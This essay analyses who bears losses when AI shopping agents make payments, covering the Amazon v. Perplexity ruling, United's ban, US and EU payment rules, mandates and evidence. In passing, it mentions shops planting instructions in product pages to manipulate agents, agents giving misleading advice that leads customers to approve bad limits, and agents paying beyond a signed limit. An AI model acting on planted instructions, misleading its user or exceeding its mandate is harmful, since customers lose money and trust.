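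The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with Perplexity's help. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their view that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent.

On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues, with a trial date of 27 September 2027 (Miller, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*, 2026), which Chesney set before the appeal ended.

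### What the ruling left open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that, on these facts, Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. It did not overturn *Power Ventures*. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity acted without authorisation, or whether a developer could ever control an agent so closely that the developer itself counts as accessing a site.

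That second question matters for agents that work in cloud browsers, where Sardine claims most agent-led shopping takes place. There, the provider's computer contacts the shop, so a court could reach a different conclusion even if the customer gave the same instructions. A provider might therefore have a legal reason to run its agent on the customer's device.

The court also left Amazon free to sue Perplexity on other grounds. In a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. As he understood the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, much as Comet's users do. If so, the case suggests that Amazon could still win on another legal theory.

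Digital-rights groups supported Perplexity. EFF argued that users operate the tool, and the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) also asked the court to reverse the injunction. If a shop's objection could make a customer's choice of browser count as computer hacking, the shop would have great power over which software people use. Goldman accepts that sites need some way to keep out hostile traffic but expects their owners to claim more control than they need.

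In a footnote, the court said that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Amazon may therefore be able to forbid customers to use agents and take action against those who do, even if it cannot use the hacking law against Perplexity.

### United's ban

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines used its contract terms to ban unauthorised third-party AI agents from booking its flights. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that an agent needs written permission to access United's website or app. The ban also covers bookings through travel agencies and applies even when the traveller supervises the agent. United says it will cancel prohibited reservations without notice but honour those made before the ban.

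A mandate would not exempt a traveller from these terms, because it proves only that she gave permission. She would bear the immediate loss if United cancelled her ticket. People may still use AI to research flights, and Kayak and Google Flights still list United's fares.

United gave security as one reason, saying that customers who share their login details with an assistant risk unintended purchases, account changes and misuse of their frequent-flyer miles. Indicio's story of Sarah's missing miles describes the same danger. According to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline also said that automated check-in could violate federal rules, because passengers must confirm that their luggage contains no prohibited items. United did not claim that the government had banned AI bookings.

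United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, also gave a commercial reason, saying, "I don’t want to create another middleman". His concern is realistic, because Meta plans to charge businesses fees on purchases that Muse arranges, and an airline that lets agents control its bookings could come to depend on the companies that run them. Scoped tokens and mandates could reduce the need to share passwords, but they would not remove the threat of a new middleman, so United may keep its ban even if security improves.

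Other businesses have made different choices. The Paypers' *United Airlines restricts AI agents over security risks* reports that Amazon blocks Muse while Walmart has partnered with Meta, and that Expedia and Booking work with OpenAI. Southwest Airlines lets customers search its flights in ChatGPT but sends them to its own website to pay. Travel Noire reports that Delta and American also allow some AI-assisted transactions, under differing policies. An airline that accepts agents can still protect itself by holding customers responsible for what their agents do.

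### Rules for unauthorised payments

Once a shop has accepted an order from an AI agent, the customer can recover a loss only through a claim against a person or company. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of legal slides, explains that an agent in US agency law must be a person with legal capacity, and that nobody can sue an AI system. The payment method affects which claims the customer has.

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Muse connects to customers' bank accounts through the financial technology company Plaid, so some of its purchases may fall under Regulation E. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) covers both cards and bank payments.

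| Rules | When a payment is unauthorised | Customer's usual maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Someone else started it without actual authority, and she received no benefit | $50 if she reports a stolen card or login within two business days of learning of the theft; up to $500 if she reports later, and possibly more if she also ignores her statements |
| Regulation Z | Someone else used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and she received no benefit | $50 |
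| PSD2 | She did not consent in the way she had agreed with her bank | €50 for a lost, stolen or misused card or login, unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent |

Apparent authority arises when a cardholder's own behaviour leads a shop to reasonably believe that someone may act for her. For credit cards, this means that how the agent appears to the shop matters, as well as the permission she actually gave.

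These rules assume that either the customer or another person makes a payment, but a shopping agent is neither. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the judges acknowledged that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. They viewed Perplexity's Comet browser as a tool, which might influence payment disputes, although their decision covered only computer access.

### European authentication

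PSD2 generally requires a customer to authenticate an online payment with two independent elements from different categories: something she knows (such as a PIN), something she has (such as her phone), or something she is (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the authentication must also be tied to the amount and payee.

A customer who approves the final cart can meet this requirement. If she instead signs an open mandate for "a racket under €300 from any of three shops", the exact amount and payee have not yet been decided. Her strong authentication proves that she approved the limits, but it may not satisfy the requirement for the later payment.

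Existing exceptions solve part of the problem. A bank may let her add Tennis Warehouse to a list of trusted payees, and may then skip authentication for later payments to that shop. It may also skip authentication for payments of up to €30, subject to limits on their number or total. Merchant-initiated payments, such as subscriptions, need no new authentication if she authenticated the original agreement. None of these exceptions easily covers an agent that chooses a new shop for a €200 purchase.

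Banks also have a financial reason to be cautious. Under PSD2, if a bank does not require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. A bank that accepted open mandates too readily could therefore have to pay for the resulting fraud.

In November 2025, the European Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of PSD2. The European Commission's 2023 proposal would have given payments initiated by merchants the same refund protection as direct debits. This protection might help customers if regulators treat a purchase that an agent makes in the customer's absence as merchant-initiated. Until the new regulation applies, banks must still follow PSD2.

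### A stolen account

The customer has the strongest claim when a thief takes over her account and tells her agent to send him a $199 racket. She neither authorised the purchase nor received anything from it. Under either US regulation, her loss should normally be no more than $50 if she reports it promptly.

The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires a bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Her bank might argue that she voluntarily gave the agent access to her account, but she gave that access to the agent's company, not to the thief. Regulation E's official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when the person making it obtained access through fraud or robbery.

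In the EU, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It may try to recover the money if it can show that the customer was grossly negligent. A court might take that argument more seriously if she had given an agent her banking password rather than a limited payment token.

The thief's purchase could come with a valid mandate, because a mandate is only as reliable as the enrolment behind it. Under PSD2, a record that a payment method was used does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment, so the bank would also need evidence of how the device was registered and who controlled it.

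The shop and bank must then settle the loss between themselves. Under the usual card-network rules, the merchant bears the loss on many fraudulent online payments, but a successful 3-D Secure check usually moves it to the card issuer. A mandate would shift the loss in the same way only if the networks wrote that into their rules, which would give merchants a strong incentive to demand mandates.

### A payment above the limit

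Suppose the agent spends $310 under the player's $300 limit. Either somebody skipped the amount test or the agent paid outside the mandate.

US rules for bank payments could leave the customer with the loss. Under Regulation E, a transfer is not "unauthorised" if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made it, unless she had told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable even if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave them, for example by spending more than she allowed.

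A court could treat the agent's company like that family member, or it could treat the agent as the customer's own tool, which would make her the person who initiated the payment. She would probably lose either way. She might also lose under credit-card law if the shop reasonably believed that the agent had authority to pay.

If the bank received a signed mandate containing the $300 limit, the player can respond that the bank knew the agent had no authority to make the $310 payment. A bank usually cannot know that somebody told a relative to spend only $300. The argument is untested because no established rule says that a machine-readable mandate counts as sufficient notice to the bank. It would be weaker if only a separate credential provider had seen the limit.

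Her position looks better in the EU, where a payment requires her consent. A payment above the signed maximum falls outside that consent, at least if her bank had agreed to let her give it through mandates. The signed limit and the final payment would be enough to prove the mistake, without examining the language model's reasoning.

Even then, a court would have to decide whether the whole $310 was unauthorised or only the extra $10. If the player kept and used the racket, her bank could argue that she had benefited from the payment. Returning the racket promptly would strengthen her claim.

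### The wrong racket

The $120 payment for the child's racket is harder to dispute because it is within every limit. Here the mandate helps the bank and the shop, since it proves that the player authorised purchases of up to $300 at Tennis Warehouse. Payment law does not usually treat a payment as unauthorised just because the customer dislikes the purchase.

She may be bound by the contract too. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include a shopping agent. Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms, so the player cannot cancel the order simply because no human checked the cart.

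The act does allow an individual to undo a mistake she made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also notify the other party promptly, follow any reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. This rule could protect her if she accidentally ordered ten rackets from an automated shop that had no confirmation page.

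The law does not clearly apply when a buyer's own agent makes the mistake while dealing with the shop's agent. A court might treat her agent's error as hers and let her cancel, or it might find that the shop offered a chance to correct the error by showing her agent the final cart. The law's drafters did not have to consider whether a confirmation read only by the buyer's software is enough.

A credit-card dispute is unlikely to help if the shop sent what it promised. US card rules let customers dispute goods that were not delivered as agreed, but the signed cart would show a child's racket. The customer would have a better claim if the shop had described the racket as an adult one. If the shop planted instructions in the product description to manipulate her agent, she might also accuse it of deception. In that case, a copy of the product page as the agent saw it would be better evidence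 than the mandate.

Returning the racket may be the simplest remedy. EU consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay return postage. In the US, the player usually depends on the shop's return policy. The EU right does not cover leisure services booked for a particular date, so it would not help someone whose agent booked the wrong concert or coffee tasting.

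She could also claim against the agent's company, especially if its records showed that she had asked for an adult racket, although her contract with it may limit what it owes her. A new EU product-liability directive applies to products, including software, sold from 9 December 2026. It does not compensate customers for purely financial loss, so it would be more relevant to an agent that caused an injury than to one that ordered the wrong size.

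### Evidence for a dispute

AP2's first version included an illustrative table of how responsibility for disputes might be divided. A technical protocol cannot bind banks and customers to that division without contracts, network rules or law. AP2's records are still useful for working out where a purchase went wrong.

If an investigator repeats the tests and finds that the cart breaks a limit, the company that accepted the cart has to explain why it did. But the purchase of the child's racket passes every test, so the investigator needs the player's original conversation with her agent, which neither her bank nor the shop has.

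The agent's company has this conversation and may also have the only complete record of the product pages its agent read, so it controls the evidence that could show its own mistake. If it can delete those records after a week, the player may be unable to prove what she asked for. A sensible rule would require the company to keep them for at least as long as a customer can dispute the payment, and to give the customer a copy. Those records would contain private conversations, so the company should release only the parts about the purchase.

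The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is working on ways to identify agents and establish delegation, which could make this evidence more consistent. A common way to record which agent acted and for whom would help in disputes over stolen accounts, but not in disputes over who should pay when a correctly identified agent buys the wrong racket.

### Who should pay

Customers decide whether to use an agent and how much freedom to give it. Holding them responsible for losses would encourage them to set careful limits. It would also discourage false claims, such as a customer using a racket for a month and then saying her agent ordered it by mistake. However, customers cannot inspect the model or its hidden instructions, and they may approve bad limits because of the agent's misleading advice, as in the camera experiment by Aviv and colleagues.

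The agent's company is in a better position to prevent those failures because it can choose and test the model, control the software around it and stop the agent from using payment methods outside the mandate. If the company charges businesses for transactions, as Meta plans to, it can use some of that income to compensate customers. But no company can know every preference a customer leaves unstated. Unlimited responsibility could keep small developers out of the market and lead larger ones to ask customers for approval so often that delegating saves no time.

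Shops know what they are selling, and some may try to manipulate agents, so they should pay for losses caused by false descriptions, planted instructions and goods that differ from the signed cart. Charging an honest shop because another company's agent misunderstood a customer would be unfair, and would give more businesses a reason to follow United and refuse agents altogether.

Banks can return a customer's money quickly and spread fraud losses over many accounts. They already have procedures for investigating stolen cards. But they do not see the purchased items, and if they had to refund every disappointing purchase, they would either charge customers more or block more payments made by agents.

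A workable way to divide losses would be by what each company could have checked. After a stolen-account purchase, the bank should refund the customer and then recover the money from any company whose poor security allowed the theft. If an agent exceeds a signed limit, the verifier that ignored the limit or the agent company that paid outside the mandate should bear the loss. If a purchase was authorised but the customer doesn't want the item, the customer should usually return it first. The agent's company should cover the postage and any remaining loss if its records show that the customer asked for something else.
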